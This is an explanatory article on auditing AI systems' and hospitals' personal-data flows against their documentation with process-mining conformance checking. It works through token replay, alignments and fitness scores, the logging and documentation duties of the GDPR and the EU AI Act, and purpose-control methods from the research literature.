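# Auditing an AI system's data flows against its documentation with process-mining conformance checking

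## What conformance checking compares, and how it would apply to an AI system

Conformance checking is a method for finding where a process departed from the way it should run. It belongs to process mining, which studies processes through the records computer systems keep of them. An analyst supplies a log of events and a formal description of the allowed behaviour, and software compares the two. Companies use it to check whether work such as purchasing or order handling follows internal rules and outside regulation, although *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is not yet widely used in practice.

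An AI system that handles personal data is a process in the same sense. A customer writes to a support chatbot, software fetches the customer's order, a language model drafts an answer, and a copy of the conversation goes into storage. The company will normally have written about these steps in records of processing, technical documentation, a privacy policy or contracts with suppliers, which together make up its declared documentation.

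If someone can turn an AI system's documentation into a formal model and its activity into an event log, conformance checking should show whether the system uses personal data as documented. No published study appears to have done this end to end for a deployed AI system. The comparison itself is well understood, though, and a small invented example can show how it would work and where it would go wrong.

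### Event logs and cases

An event log is a time-ordered record of events. Conformance checking requires each event to name at least a case, an activity and a time, according to the literature review *Conformance checking* by Dunzer, Matzner and colleagues (2019). A case is one run of the process, such as one loan application, and its ordered events form a trace.

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and each customer request is a case. One trace might look like this:

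| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| req-2041 | receive | 10:02:11 |
| req-2041 | retrieve order | 10:02:12 |
| req-2041 | call model | 10:02:13 |
| req-2041 | export transcript | 10:02:16 |
| req-2041 | reply | 10:02:17 |
| req-2041 | delete | 10:32:17 |

Real AI systems rarely produce such a tidy table. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the software company SAP built one for AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through software tools. Platforms that monitor agents already record a lot of data, but they format it for debugging and don't use a fixed set of activity names across cases. The team therefore defined a short list of event types (a user's prompt, an agent starting or finishing, a call to the language model, the use of a tool, a hand-over to another agent) and treated each whole conversation as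 one case. They tested this on 371 cases from a simulated coffee shop staffed by four agents. Among other things, the check found that an ordering agent had skipped the required calculation of the total. The cases came from a workshop where failures were deliberately induced, so they show that the conversion works but provide little evidence of how often agents deviate in real use.

Their design also has limits that matter for personal data. A call to the language model is a single event, and nothing that happens inside it is logged separately. A conversation counts as one case even if the customer changes the subject halfway through. Some data flows don't belong to any single case. If the shop copied the day's transcripts to another company each night, the job might produce one event for thousands of requests. Whoever builds the log must either attach that event to every request it covers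 or, more easily, leave it out.

### The normative model

The shop's documentation lists six steps: receive, redact, retrieve order, call model, reply, delete. "Redact" means removing personal details from the customer's message, and "call model" means sending the text to the language model, which writes the reply. The term "normative model" uses "model" in a different sense. It means a formal description of the behaviour that is allowed or required, in this case the six steps in their order.

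Most techniques express the normative model as a Petri net; 28 of the 37 papers in the 2019 review did so. A Petri net consists of places and transitions connected by arrows. Tokens in the places mark how far a case has progressed. Each transition stands for an activity and can fire only if every place with an arrow into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and puts one into each place that the transition points to. The support assistant's model needs six transitions in a row, with a place before each one and a place after the last, making seven places. A case starts with one token in the first place and is complete when that token reaches the last.

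An analyst can also write the normative model as a list of rules, such as "redaction comes before the call to the language model" and "every request ends in deletion", and test each trace against them. Privacy documents often resemble such a list more than a flow chart. But a list of rules permits whatever it does not forbid, so an undocumented export of data passes unless somebody wrote a rule against it. A Petri net of the six steps excludes everything that is not in it, so it flags the export as a deviation even if nobody thought of exports. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a rule called purpose limitation, under which an organisation that collects personal data for stated purposes may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The Petri net seems safer for checking compliance with this rule, though it produces more false alarms.

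### Three links between the documentation and the system

An audit of this kind depends on three links, and each can fail while the others hold.

To turn the documentation into a model, somebody has to translate its prose into steps or rules. If the shop has written only that it redacts messages "before using AI", the order lookup could come before or after redaction. An analyst who fixes the sequence as redact, then retrieve, has added a requirement that the shop never wrote. The opposite error is to leave out a written duty because it is hard to formalise. EU law sets duties for both documentation and logging, which affect how much material an auditor has.

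The link from system to log requires the software to record what it actually did. This is mostly an engineering task. A developer decides which functions write events, what those events are called, and how long the company keeps them.

Tax (2019), in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data*, draws the system's behaviour, the behaviour in the log and the behaviour the model allows as three overlapping sets. Conformance checking compares only the last two. For a data audit, the worrying part of the system's behaviour is data use that the documentation does not allow and the log does not contain, because comparing the log with the model cannot detect it.

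Software can compare the log with the model without much human judgement. Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, did this on encrypted data, using encryption that allows arithmetic on values without decrypting them. The log's owner sends one encrypted event at a time, and the model's owner advances the check without learning what the event was. The researchers tested the method on a synthetic log. A shop could in principle let an outside auditor check its assistant this way without handing over customer records, but the auditor would still be checking only the events the shop chose to supply.

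### Token replay

The older of the two main ways of comparing a trace with a Petri net is token replay. The software goes through the trace event by event and fires the matching transition each time. Where a transition lacks a token that it needs, the software inserts one and carries on. It counts the tokens produced (*p*), consumed (*c*), missing (*m*) and remaining at the end (*r*). Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, give the resulting score, called fitness, as

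fitness = ½(1 − *m*/*c*) + ½(1 − *r*/*p*)

It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the trace replays without any trouble.

The support assistant's trace, leaving out the export for now, shows how the replay works. The token at the start counts as produced. Receive fires and moves it to the place in front of redact. The next event is retrieve order, but the place in front of that transition is empty because the log has no redaction. The software inserts a token there (*m* = 1), retrieve order fires, and the rest follows normally. At the end, the software consumes the token in the last place, and one token remains in front of redact (*r* = 1). Six tokens produced and six consumed give ½(1 − 1/6) + ½(1 − 1/6) = 0.83.

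The normative model has no transition with the export's name, so token replay has nothing to fire for that event. Tax found that the original description of token replay does not specify what to do in this situation. PM4Py, an open-source process-mining library, has a setting that counts such events towards fitness, but it is off by default. With the export skipped, the assistant scores 0.83 whether or not the log contains the export. This is a serious defect for an audit of data flows, because an activity that appears nowhere in the documentation is exactly what the auditor is looking for.

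Inserted tokens can also hide later deviations, a problem Berti and van der Aalst call "token flooding". When a case differs a lot from the model, the checking software inserts so many tokens that later deviations look normal, and the case scores too high. A mild version can occur in the support assistant. Suppose the assistant redacts the message after the call to the language model, when the personal details have already gone out. The leftover token in front of redact lets the late redaction replay as if it were normal. Seven tokens are produced and seven consumed, with one missing and one remaining, which gives a score of 0.86, higher than for no redaction at all. Berti and van der Aalst propose ways to remove the superfluous tokens.

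The score also depends on how the analyst draws the net. Tax replays one incomplete trace on two nets that allow exactly the same behaviour, but one net has an extra silent transition, a step that leaves no event. The fitness is 2/3 on one net and 3/4 on the other, and a long enough chain of silent transitions brings it arbitrarily close to 1. Token replay remains in use because it is fast, while the alternative gets slow on long traces and complicated models.

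### Alignments

That alternative is the alignment, the cheapest step-by-step matching of a trace to a run that the model allows. Software searches through the possible runs for it, typically treating the search as a shortest-path problem. For the support assistant the normative model allows only one run, so it is easy to do by hand:

| Event log | Normative model | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|
| receive | receive | synchronous |
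| – | redact | model move |
| retrieve order | retrieve order | synchronous |
| call model | call model | synchronous |
| export transcript | – | log move |
| reply | reply | synchronous |
| delete | delete | synchronous |

A synchronous move pairs a recorded event with the same step in the model. A model move is a step that the model requires but the log does not show. A log move is a recorded event that the model does not allow at that point. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) defines the optimal alignment as the one with the fewest log and model moves. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) gives a more general definition, in which synchronous moves have zero cost, every other visible move has a positive cost, and the optimal alignment has the lowest total cost.

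With a cost of 1 for each mismatch, the support assistant's alignment costs 2. To turn this into a fitness between 0 and 1, the usual formula, which PM4Py also uses, divides by the worst case:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment) / (cost of the worst alignment)

In the worst alignment, no event matches a step of the model, so all six events become log moves and all six steps become model moves, for a total cost of 12. The fitness is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, which equals the token replay score by coincidence. Here the export contributes half of the cost of 2, whereas token replay skipped it.

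*Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) uses a different convention and divides the synchronous moves by all moves, which would give the assistant 5/7, or 0.71. None of these numbers measures harm. If the shop's software also logged 30 routine steps per request, and the documentation listed all of them, the same missing redaction and export would give a fitness of 1 − 2/72 = 0.97. An auditor should therefore read the moves first and the score afterwards, if at all. The moves also need careful reading, because several alignments can be equally optimal and software often returns just one, so which activity appears as the deviation is partly arbitrary.

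### When the export goes unrecorded

Now suppose the export happens as before but writes no event, leaving five events in the trace. The alignment has one model move, for the missing redaction, so its cost is 1. The worst-case cost is 11, from five log moves plus six model moves. Fitness becomes 1 − 1/11 = 0.91.

The score has risen from 0.83 to 0.91 only because the offending event went unrecorded. The assistant treats the customer's data no better than before. Deleting an event that was a log move always raises fitness if the cost *c* is below the worst case *w*, because it takes 1 off both, and (*c* − 1)/(*w* − 1) is then smaller than *c*/*w*. Losing the record of a permitted step lowers fitness. If the original trace had kept the export and lost its delete event, fitness would have fallen to 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. A company that logs all its documented steps and none of its undocumented ones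 will therefore score better than an equally compliant company that logs everything.

Heavier penalties do not help, because they increase the fitness gained by leaving an export out of the log. An auditor who considers exports especially serious could set the cost of that log move at 10. With the export in the log, the total cost is then 11 out of a worst case of 21, and fitness drops to 0.48. Without it, fitness is still 0.91.

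The missing quantity is log coverage, the share of actual data uses that leave an event in the log being checked. In the example it fell from six out of six to five out of six, but we know this only because the example is invented. An auditor can't calculate log coverage from the log alone and needs an independent view of the system, such as its source code, its network traffic or the accounts of the companies that might have received the data.

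### What a move suggests about the data

*Business Process Variant Analysis* explains the two kinds of mismatch: a log move means that something happened when it was not allowed, and a model move means that something expected did not happen. The log move on "export transcript" suggests that a customer's conversation was sent somewhere the documentation does not mention, possibly for a purpose the customer was never told about. The model move on "redact" suggests that the language model received the message with the personal details still in it. A model move on "delete" would suggest that the shop kept data it should have erased.

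All of these are suspicions. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) notes that mismatches can also arise because someone did not model or record every activity, and in a data audit that can happen in many ordinary ways. The redaction may have run inside another service that writes no events. If it was logged under a name like "filter text" and nobody matched that name to the documentation's "redact", the alignment will contain both a model move and a log move for one step that ran correctly. Slightly different clocks on two servers can make two events appear in the wrong order, which produces the same pair of moves. A deletion due after 30 days will be missing from any log that ends after seven days. And "export transcript" might be a backup that the shop described properly in a contract the analyst did not use when building the model.

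The alignment looks the same in each of these situations, but it shows the auditor which request to examine, between which two events, and at what time. For the missing redaction, the auditor would next examine the text that reached the language model. If it contains the customer's address, the model move reflects a redaction that really was missed.

Synchronous moves can also hide problems. The delete event at the end of the trace matches the documentation, but a copy of the transcript had already left the shop's system. A redact event would show that a redaction function ran, but not that it removed everything it should have. "Retrieve order" matches even if the software fetched a different customer's order, because a basic alignment compares only the names and sequence of activities. Extended versions also compare data operations and the roles of those who perform them.

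### Models that allow too much

Documentation is often less strict than the normative model used so far. Suppose the shop's privacy policy also says that it uses conversations "to provide and improve our services", and the analyst reads this as permission for an optional export after the call to the language model. The log move disappears and fitness rises to 1 − 1/12 = 0.92. If the analyst kept loosening the model, the result would be what process miners call a flower model, which allows any of its activities at any time. Every trace made up of those activities fits it perfectly, so the support assistant would score 1 despite the missing redaction and the export.

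Precision measures this problem. It is the share of the behaviour allowed by the model that also occurs in the log, whereas fitness is the share of the recorded behaviour that the model allows. A flower model has very low precision. When fitness is high but precision is low, the check may have had little chance of finding a deviation.

The warning is imperfect for an audit. Process miners developed precision largely to judge models that software had derived from a log, where unused behaviour is a flaw. A normative model may allow more than the log contains for innocent reasons. For example, the documentation may provide for refunds or legal requests that no customer made that month. Tax also describes cases where researchers disagree about what a precision measure should report. Testing the normative model directly is probably more useful. The auditor writes a few traces that the documentation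 clearly forbids, such as a request that reaches the language model unredacted, and runs them through the check. If they score a fitness of 1, the same score on the real log does not show that the system follows its documentation.

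## EU documentation and logging duties as inputs to a check

Companies write much of their documentation because the law requires it, and EU law specifies what they must document in far more detail than what their systems must log. The two most important laws here are the GDPR, which covers organisations that handle personal data, with or without AI, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

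### Purposes and records under the GDPR

Article 5(1)(b) sets out the purpose limitation rule and requires the stated purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Article 5(2) makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for following this rule and being able to demonstrate that it does. The article doesn't specify what form the proof must take. An event log would help, but a company can also offer policies, contracts and written assessments.

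Article 30 is more concrete. A controller must keep a record of its processing activities that gives the purposes, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it must add time limits for erasure and a general description of security measures. The shop's entry for its support assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
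| Purpose | Answering customer requests |
| People and data | Customers: name, contact details, orders, messages |
| Recipients | Hosting company, supplier of the language model |
| Erasure | Within 30 days of the request |
| Security | Access controls; redaction of personal details where possible |

An analyst can take a few checkable rules from this entry. Messages may go only to the listed recipients, and each request must end in deletion within 30 days. The recipient rule would catch the transcript export from the earlier example if the log names the company that received the transcript and that company doesn't count as a "hosting company". But the entry doesn't specify the order of steps, so it doesn't require redaction before the call to the language model, and "where possible" excuses any request that skipped redaction. A record that satisfies Article 30 therefore supports only a short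 list of rules, much less than the six-step Petri net.

The record also describes kinds of work, so one entry covers every request the assistant handles. Article 30 does not require the shop to record each time it looks up a customer's order.

### Technical documentation under the AI Act

AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces the AI Act's definitions, which distinguish the provider of an AI system from its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. High-risk systems include those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. They also include AI that works as a safety component of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The duties below apply to high-risk systems,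 so they would cover a bank's system for scoring loan applicants but probably not the shop's support assistant.

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation. As amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in July 2026, the article says this documentation must let national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that assess some products before sale) judge whether the system complies. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents.

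Several items on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page would help build a normative model. The provider has to describe the system architecture, "explaining how software components build on or feed into each other". For the loan system, this description might show that one component fetches an applicant's credit history, another calculates a score and a third passes the score to a loan officer. The provider also gives specifications for the input data "as appropriate" and, for trained models, describes where the training data came from and how it selected them.

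Annex IV does not require the documentation to state why each kind of personal data was originally collected, who receives it or when it must be deleted. It does require the system's "intended purpose", but in the AI Act that phrase means the use the provider intends for the system, whereas in the GDPR purpose is tied to the data. If a bank feeds the loan system payment records that it collected only to detect fraud, the system still serves its intended purpose, but the bank may be breaching purpose limitation.

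An auditor therefore needs both the Annex IV documentation and the Article 30 record to build a useful normative model, because only the first describes the steps and only the second gives the purposes of the data. Different organisations often write the two documents. The software company that provides the loan system draws up the technical documentation, and the bank keeps the record of processing. Someone also has to decide that the "credit history" in one is the "financial data" in the other. Annex IV sets no level of detail for the architecture, so a diagram with five boxes and a description of 200 functions might both be acceptable, but they would lead to very different models.

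### What a high-risk system must log

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act contain the logging rules, which Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces in a non-binding guide for companies. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logging must cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation, but the list does not include purpose limitation.

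The AAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the provider has to decide based on the system's risk assessment and intended purpose. AESIA suggests deciding, for each measure in the risk management plan, whether it needs an event as evidence. A provider could well conclude that it must log every access to personal data, because the relevant risks include those to fundamental rights, such as data protection. But a provider that never identified transcript exports as a risk would have no reason to log them, even though they are the events an auditor most wants to see.

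AESIA also lists the fields that AI logs most often contain, including the date and time of each action, the user or system behind it, the version of the model, and the identity, source and type of the input data. A log with all of these fields would be good material for conformance checking, but it would have two gaps. First, the list mentions "context and purpose", but this means the purpose of the log record, not the purpose of using the data. Second, the AI Act defines input data as data on the basis of which a system produces an output. When the shop sends a finished transcript to another company, the assistant is no longer using the transcript as input, so a log of all input data would miss the export.

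For one type of system the Act does fix a minimum. Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Their logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
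- the people who verified the results

Suppose a camera system compares 20,000 faces with a watch list in one day and finds four matches. A minimal log would contain one period of use, the name of the watch list, the four matching images and the people who checked them. If each comparison counts as a use of personal data, only four of the 20,000 uses have their own entry, and log coverage is 0.02%. This gap is reasonable, because keeping the other 19,996 images would create a large new store of biometric data about people nobody was looking for. The system could log the time of each comparison without the image, but the Act doesn't require it to.

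The same minimum supports one useful check. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. An auditor could test whether each match in the log has two different names beside it. It is harder to tell whether those people confirmed the match before anybody acted on it, because the minimum includes no times for the confirmations and no record of the action.

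Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

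Six months of logs is enough to check the shop's 30-day deletion, but a bank that promises to erase rejected loan applications after three years would need to keep its log for longer to check that promise. Keeping a log for longer usually means keeping personal data for longer too. AESIA's example of a log for a system that evaluates employees for promotion includes their profiles, their scores and the assessors' comments. The employer would need to document that log as a use of personal data and eventually delete it.

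### Which duties apply in December 2026

The duties in Articles 11, 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

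If a provider lawfully put a type and model of high-risk system on the market before the new date, the duties cover it only once its design changes significantly. A private bank could therefore run a loan system from 2026 for many years without needing an Article 12 log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also extends simplified technical documentation from small and medium-sized enterprises to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Both may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. This will save them work, but it may well leave an analyst with less to model.

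The new Article 4a was not postponed. It lets organisations use special categories of personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in AI systems when no other data would be sufficient. An analyst could easily turn its conditions into rules. No other party may receive or access the data. The organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must explain in its record of processing why it needed them. It must also have "strict controls and documentation of the access", which is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a record of each data use. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a list of authorised staff would be enough or whether each access needs its own entry.

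The technical standard ISO/IEC 24970 could eventually make AI logs more uniform. It sets requirements for logging events in AI systems and, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, includes a supporting information model. If that model fixes names and fields, it could spare analysts some of the work the SAP team did to define its own event types. The standard is also designed for use with a risk management system, so it may let the provider choose which events to log, as the Act does.

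National standards bodies voted on the first full draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the ISO/IEC standard had reached the final-draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard under the Act, which deals with quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty, but no company can do this for logging yet.

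### Process mining for the compliance work itself

Process miners took an interest in the AI Act as soon as the Commission proposed it. Pery, Rafiei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining* that the work of complying with the Act would be spread over many departments, outside parties and computer systems, and that process mining could make it visible. They suggested using process mining to find gaps and bottlenecks in compliance tasks, compare how different teams carry out those tasks, and raise alerts when a team departs from the prescribed path.

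In such a check, a case might be one AI system on its way to market, with events such as "risk assessment finished", "training data reviewed" and "release approved". An alignment could show that somebody approved the release before the data review. These events may be easier to obtain than records of data use, because companies often manage approvals in software that logs them. But a completed review does not show which data the system used after release, so an audit of data flows has to check the system itself rather than the compliance work that Pery and colleagues proposed to check.

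### Treating a purpose as a business process

The most useful proposal for data flows, *On Purpose and by Necessity* (Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, 2018), predates the AI Act. It starts from the problem that software rarely contains anything that represents a purpose. A programmer can find every line of a shop's code that reads customers' e-mail addresses, but cannot tell from the code whether the shop reads them to send invoices, reset passwords or send unwanted advertising.

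Companies do describe purposes elsewhere, in their models of business processes. A process such as order fulfilment has a goal, and its model also shows which data the staff and software collect and use on the way. Basin and colleagues therefore identify each purpose with a business process. They describe a company's data use as a process collection (*P*, *D*, *DU*, *DC*):

- *P* is the set of processes.
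- *D* is the set of data classes, meaning kinds of data such as "credit card number" and not individual card numbers.
- *DU* is the set of pairs (*d*, *p*) in which process *p* uses data class *d*.
- *DC* is the set of pairs (*d*, *p*) in which process *p* collects data class *d*.

Their example is an online shop with four processes. "Customer" stands for a customer's name and contact details.

| Process | Collects (*DC*) | Uses (*DU*) |
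|---|---|---|
| Register Customer | customer, credit card number | – |
| Purchase | order | customer, credit card number |
| Mass Marketing | – | customer |
| Targeted Marketing | profile | customer, order, profile |

The Register Customer process collects data that only other processes use later, which makes purpose limitation difficult. Staff usually know their own process well, but few people in a company have an overview of how data move between processes.

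In this scheme, a privacy policy is a set of statements of the form "We use *d* for *p*". The shop's *DU* contains six pairs, so its policy needs six statements, such as "We use order for Targeted Marketing". To check an existing policy, the analyst extracts its pairs, *DP*, and compares them with *DU*, which they should match exactly. A pair only in *DU* is a use that the policy leaves out. A pair only in *DP* means that the shop is asking permission for a use that no process carries out, which Basin and colleagues also count as a violation of purpose limitation.

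Real policies are often too vague for this. In an informal survey that included Facebook, Google and IBM, Basin and colleagues found that policies consisted essentially of a list of data and a list of uses, mostly with no indication of which data served which use. If the shop wrote its policy that way, it would list four data classes and three uses (purchases, mass marketing and targeted marketing). An analyst would have to read that as permission for all 12 combinations, including the use of credit card numbers for mass marketing, although the shop needs only six.

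### Adding a model-training process

Now suppose the shop starts to train a recommendation model on past orders. The analyst adds a fifth process, Train Recommendation Model, and one new pair to *DU*:

*DU*′ = *DU* ∪ {(order, Train Recommendation Model)}

The policy still has its original six statements. The comparison gives

*DU*′ \ *DP* = {(order, Train Recommendation Model)}

and *DP* \ *DU*′ is empty. The report to the shop would be a single missing statement: "We use order for Train Recommendation Model." This is exactly the kind of result an auditor would want, and it takes no event log at all.

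The comparison can detect the training only if someone has drawn it as a separate process. If the marketing department sees the recommendation model as another tool for targeted advertising, the analyst may place the training inside Targeted Marketing. The policy already contains the pair (order, Targeted Marketing), so the comparison finds no mismatch. A vague policy would make the result worse, because adding "improving our recommendations" to the list of uses would permit training on all four data classes, including credit card numbers.

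The missing statement also doesn't prove a breach. Basin and colleagues write as if the GDPR always required consent, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Article 5(1)(b) forbids incompatible purposes, but not every new purpose. A lawyer would still have to decide whether training a recommendation model is compatible with the original purpose of selling a customer shoes.

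Basin and colleagues also check for data that a company collects but never uses, since such data are clearly unnecessary. Without Targeted Marketing, no process in the original shop would use order data, so either the shop could not lawfully store them or the process collection would be incomplete. Once the training process exists, order data count as used even without Targeted Marketing. A company could therefore pass this check for any data by training a model on them. The check tests only whether data are used, and Basin and colleagues leave human auditors the harder question of whether the use is necessary.

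Similarly, the shop must delete data when no process that uses them is running or can start again. In one example, a customer revokes consent to marketing but keeps the account. Purchases can still start but marketing can't, so the shop must delete the customer's profile. The rule would also require it to delete the order data, because only Targeted Marketing uses them. A real shop needs old orders for returns and bookkeeping, but the example has no process for either. If the shop could still start Train Recommendation Model for this customer, the rule would let it keep the orders for as long as that remained possible.

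The analyst must also decide whether the trained model is a separate data class. If the model can reveal something about individual customers, the training process collects a new kind of personal data, and every process that uses the model needs its own pair in *DU*. If the analyst leaves the model out, the documented flow of order data ends at training.

### Where the method needs people or logs

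Basin and colleagues say that software cannot do the whole audit. Staff could use their Mass Marketing process to send every customer any message, such as a notice about late deliveries, an advertisement or political propaganda, and the pair (customer, Mass Marketing) would be the same each time. They propose adding a step in which an authorised employee approves the text as an advertisement. Judging necessity is just as hard to automate. A shop may say that it needs a credit card number to get paid, but an invoice might work too. Basin and colleagues also leave transfers to third parties for future work, so the basic scheme does not cover the recipient of the exported transcript.

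The policy comparison also assumes that *DU* is correct. Basin and colleagues treat this as a separate part of the audit, in which someone has to show that the software behaves as the process collection describes. If a process engine runs the software directly from the process models, much of this work can be automated. Otherwise an auditor can make spot checks or analyse the code to trace where data may flow. No program can trace this exactly for all software, so the analysis is approximate and may miss real uses or list uses that never happen. Basin and colleagues settle for treating each pair in *DU* as a possible use and ask a human auditor to confirm that it can occur.

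An event log could help here, although they do not propose one. If each event recorded a data class and the process that used it, an auditor could compare the logged pairs with *DU*. A pair found only in the log would be an undocumented use that actually happened, which is stronger evidence than a possible flow in the code. Finding a pair only in *DU* would prove little, since the use might be rare or the software might not log it. The order of events would not matter, so a log with events out of order would do. But the log would need both fields, and neither the GDPR nor Article 12 of the AI Act explicitly requires a log that links each use of personal data to a purpose.

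## Hospital records: detecting treatment data used for research

Petković, Prandi and Zannone equated a purpose with a business process in *Purpose Control* (2011), seven years before Basin and colleagues did, and they also had an event log to check. Each entry in that log has a label recording the purpose for which the employee opened the data. An algorithm then tests whether the other entries in the case fit the label.

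Hospital auditors usually inspect samples of the log by hand, which leaves most accesses unchecked. Staff at Geneva University Hospitals, for example, opened more than 20,000 records a day. Petković and colleagues invented the patients, staff and log in their hospital example, and they report no results from a real hospital. They also don't cover AI, so their method applies to AI systems only where the logs and processes are similar enough.

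### How the cardiologist got access

Jane is a patient who has not agreed to let the hospital use her data for research. Bob, a cardiologist, examined her in March 2010 and is now looking for candidates for a clinical trial. Two of the hospital's access rules matter here:

- A physician may read the clinical section of any patient's record for treatment.
- A physician may read a patient's record for a clinical trial if that patient has consented.

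If Bob had given the trial as his purpose, the hospital's system would have returned only the records of consenting patients. He gave treatment instead, and opened Jane's record at 15:01 on 15 April, less than three hours after her general practitioner (GP) had discharged her. Over 50 minutes he opened a series of records this way, under healthcare treatment (HT) case numbers from HT-10 to HT-30.

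The system allowed Bob's access because all its checks passed. A cardiologist counts as a physician, the rule covers reading the clinical section, HT-11 is a treatment case, and the task Bob named is part of treatment. The system did not check whether anyone was actually treating Jane under HT-11.

Conventional access control applies its rules once, directly before data is used, as van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*. Usage control also monitors what happens afterwards and withdraws access if necessary, but they note that such systems don't deal with the purpose for which data is used.

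A stricter system could have stopped Bob by refusing access to any cardiologist without a referral for that patient. Hospitals are reluctant to do this because, in an emergency, the doctor who needs the record may have no referral. It is safer for patients to let the doctor open the record and to check the log later.

### The log entry

Each entry has eight fields. This is the one for Jane's record in case HT-11:

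| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Bob |
| Role | Cardiologist |
| Action | Read |
| Object | Clinical section of Jane's record |
| Task | T06 (study the history and examine the patient) |
| Case | HT-11 |
| Time | 15 April 2010, 15:01 |
| Status | Success |

The task and the case together form the purpose label, which is a claim that Bob opened the record to examine Jane as part of treatment number 11.

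### The replay algorithm

Petković and colleagues draw the treatment process as a flow chart and translate it into COWS, a formal language for describing services that exchange messages. The process contains loops, because a GP who fails to reach a diagnosis examines the patient again. The algorithm follows one case through the process, entry by entry, because the loops allow infinitely many runs and software can't list them all to look for a match.

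On the way it keeps a set of configurations. Each configuration is one possible explanation of the entries so far, and it holds the current state of the process, the tasks active in that state, and the next steps that the process could reach from there. The algorithm works like this:

1. Begin with a single configuration, in which the process is about to start and no task is active.
2. Take the next entry. If its role and task are active in a configuration and its status is "success", keep that configuration as it is.
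3. Otherwise, look through the configuration's reachable next steps for one with the same role and task. If the entry's status is "failure", look for an error step instead. Each match produces a new configuration.
4. If no configuration can explain the entry, stop and return "false", which means a suspected infringement. Otherwise, drop the configurations that could not explain it and go back to step 2.
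5. When no entries are left, return "true".

Unlike an optimal alignment, the result is only a yes or a no, and the algorithm stops at the first entry it can't explain.

Case HT-1 is Jane's real treatment. It has 16 entries over about five weeks:

| Date | Entries | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 1–5 | The GP examines Jane, starts a diagnosis, cancels it, examines her again and refers her to Bob |
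| 14 March | 6–7 | Bob examines her and orders a scan |
| 20 March | 8–10 | A radiologist checks her record, makes the scan and files it |
| 30 March | 11–12 | Bob reads the scan and makes a diagnosis |
| 15 April | 13–16 | The GP reviews the results, records a diagnosis, prescribes treatment and discharges her |

The cancelled diagnosis has the status "failure". The process allows for this with an error step that leads to a state with no active task. From there, the GP may examine Jane again.

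The scan order shows why the algorithm needs more than one configuration. When Bob orders the scan, he might be ordering only a scan, or also lab tests that have not appeared in the log yet. The algorithm keeps both possibilities, and the radiologist's next entry fits both. When Bob returns to Jane's record with no lab test in the log, only the scan-only possibility still fits. All 16 entries have an explanation, so the algorithm returns "true".

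HT-11 has one entry, an examination task performed by Bob, a cardiologist. The process can only start with an examination by a GP, because a cardiologist becomes involved only after a referral. No configuration matches the entry, so the algorithm immediately returns "false".

This depends on Bob being a cardiologist. If a GP had searched for trial candidates the same way, each new case would have begun with a GP's examination, as a treatment should. The algorithm accepts unfinished cases because a real treatment may still be going on, so it would have returned "true" every time. Petković and colleagues suggest setting a maximum duration for a process and treating any case that exceeds it as an infringement. This would reveal the GP's abandoned cases, but only after that time had passed.

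### What the proofs guarantee

Petković and colleagues prove two theorems about the algorithm. The first is that it terminates on any finite log if every loop in the process contains at least one step that the log would show. Otherwise, the search for the next visible step might go round an invisible loop forever.

The second theorem is that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it returns "true" if and only if the process model allows some run that begins with these entries. A "false" therefore means that the entries don't fit the model.

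Both theorems are about a log and a model. To draw conclusions about what people in the hospital did, an auditor needs further assumptions, which the paper states. The log must contain every action that users perform, collected from all applications into one database, and nobody may have tampered with it. Each entry must also have a task and a case, and for honest work these must be correct.

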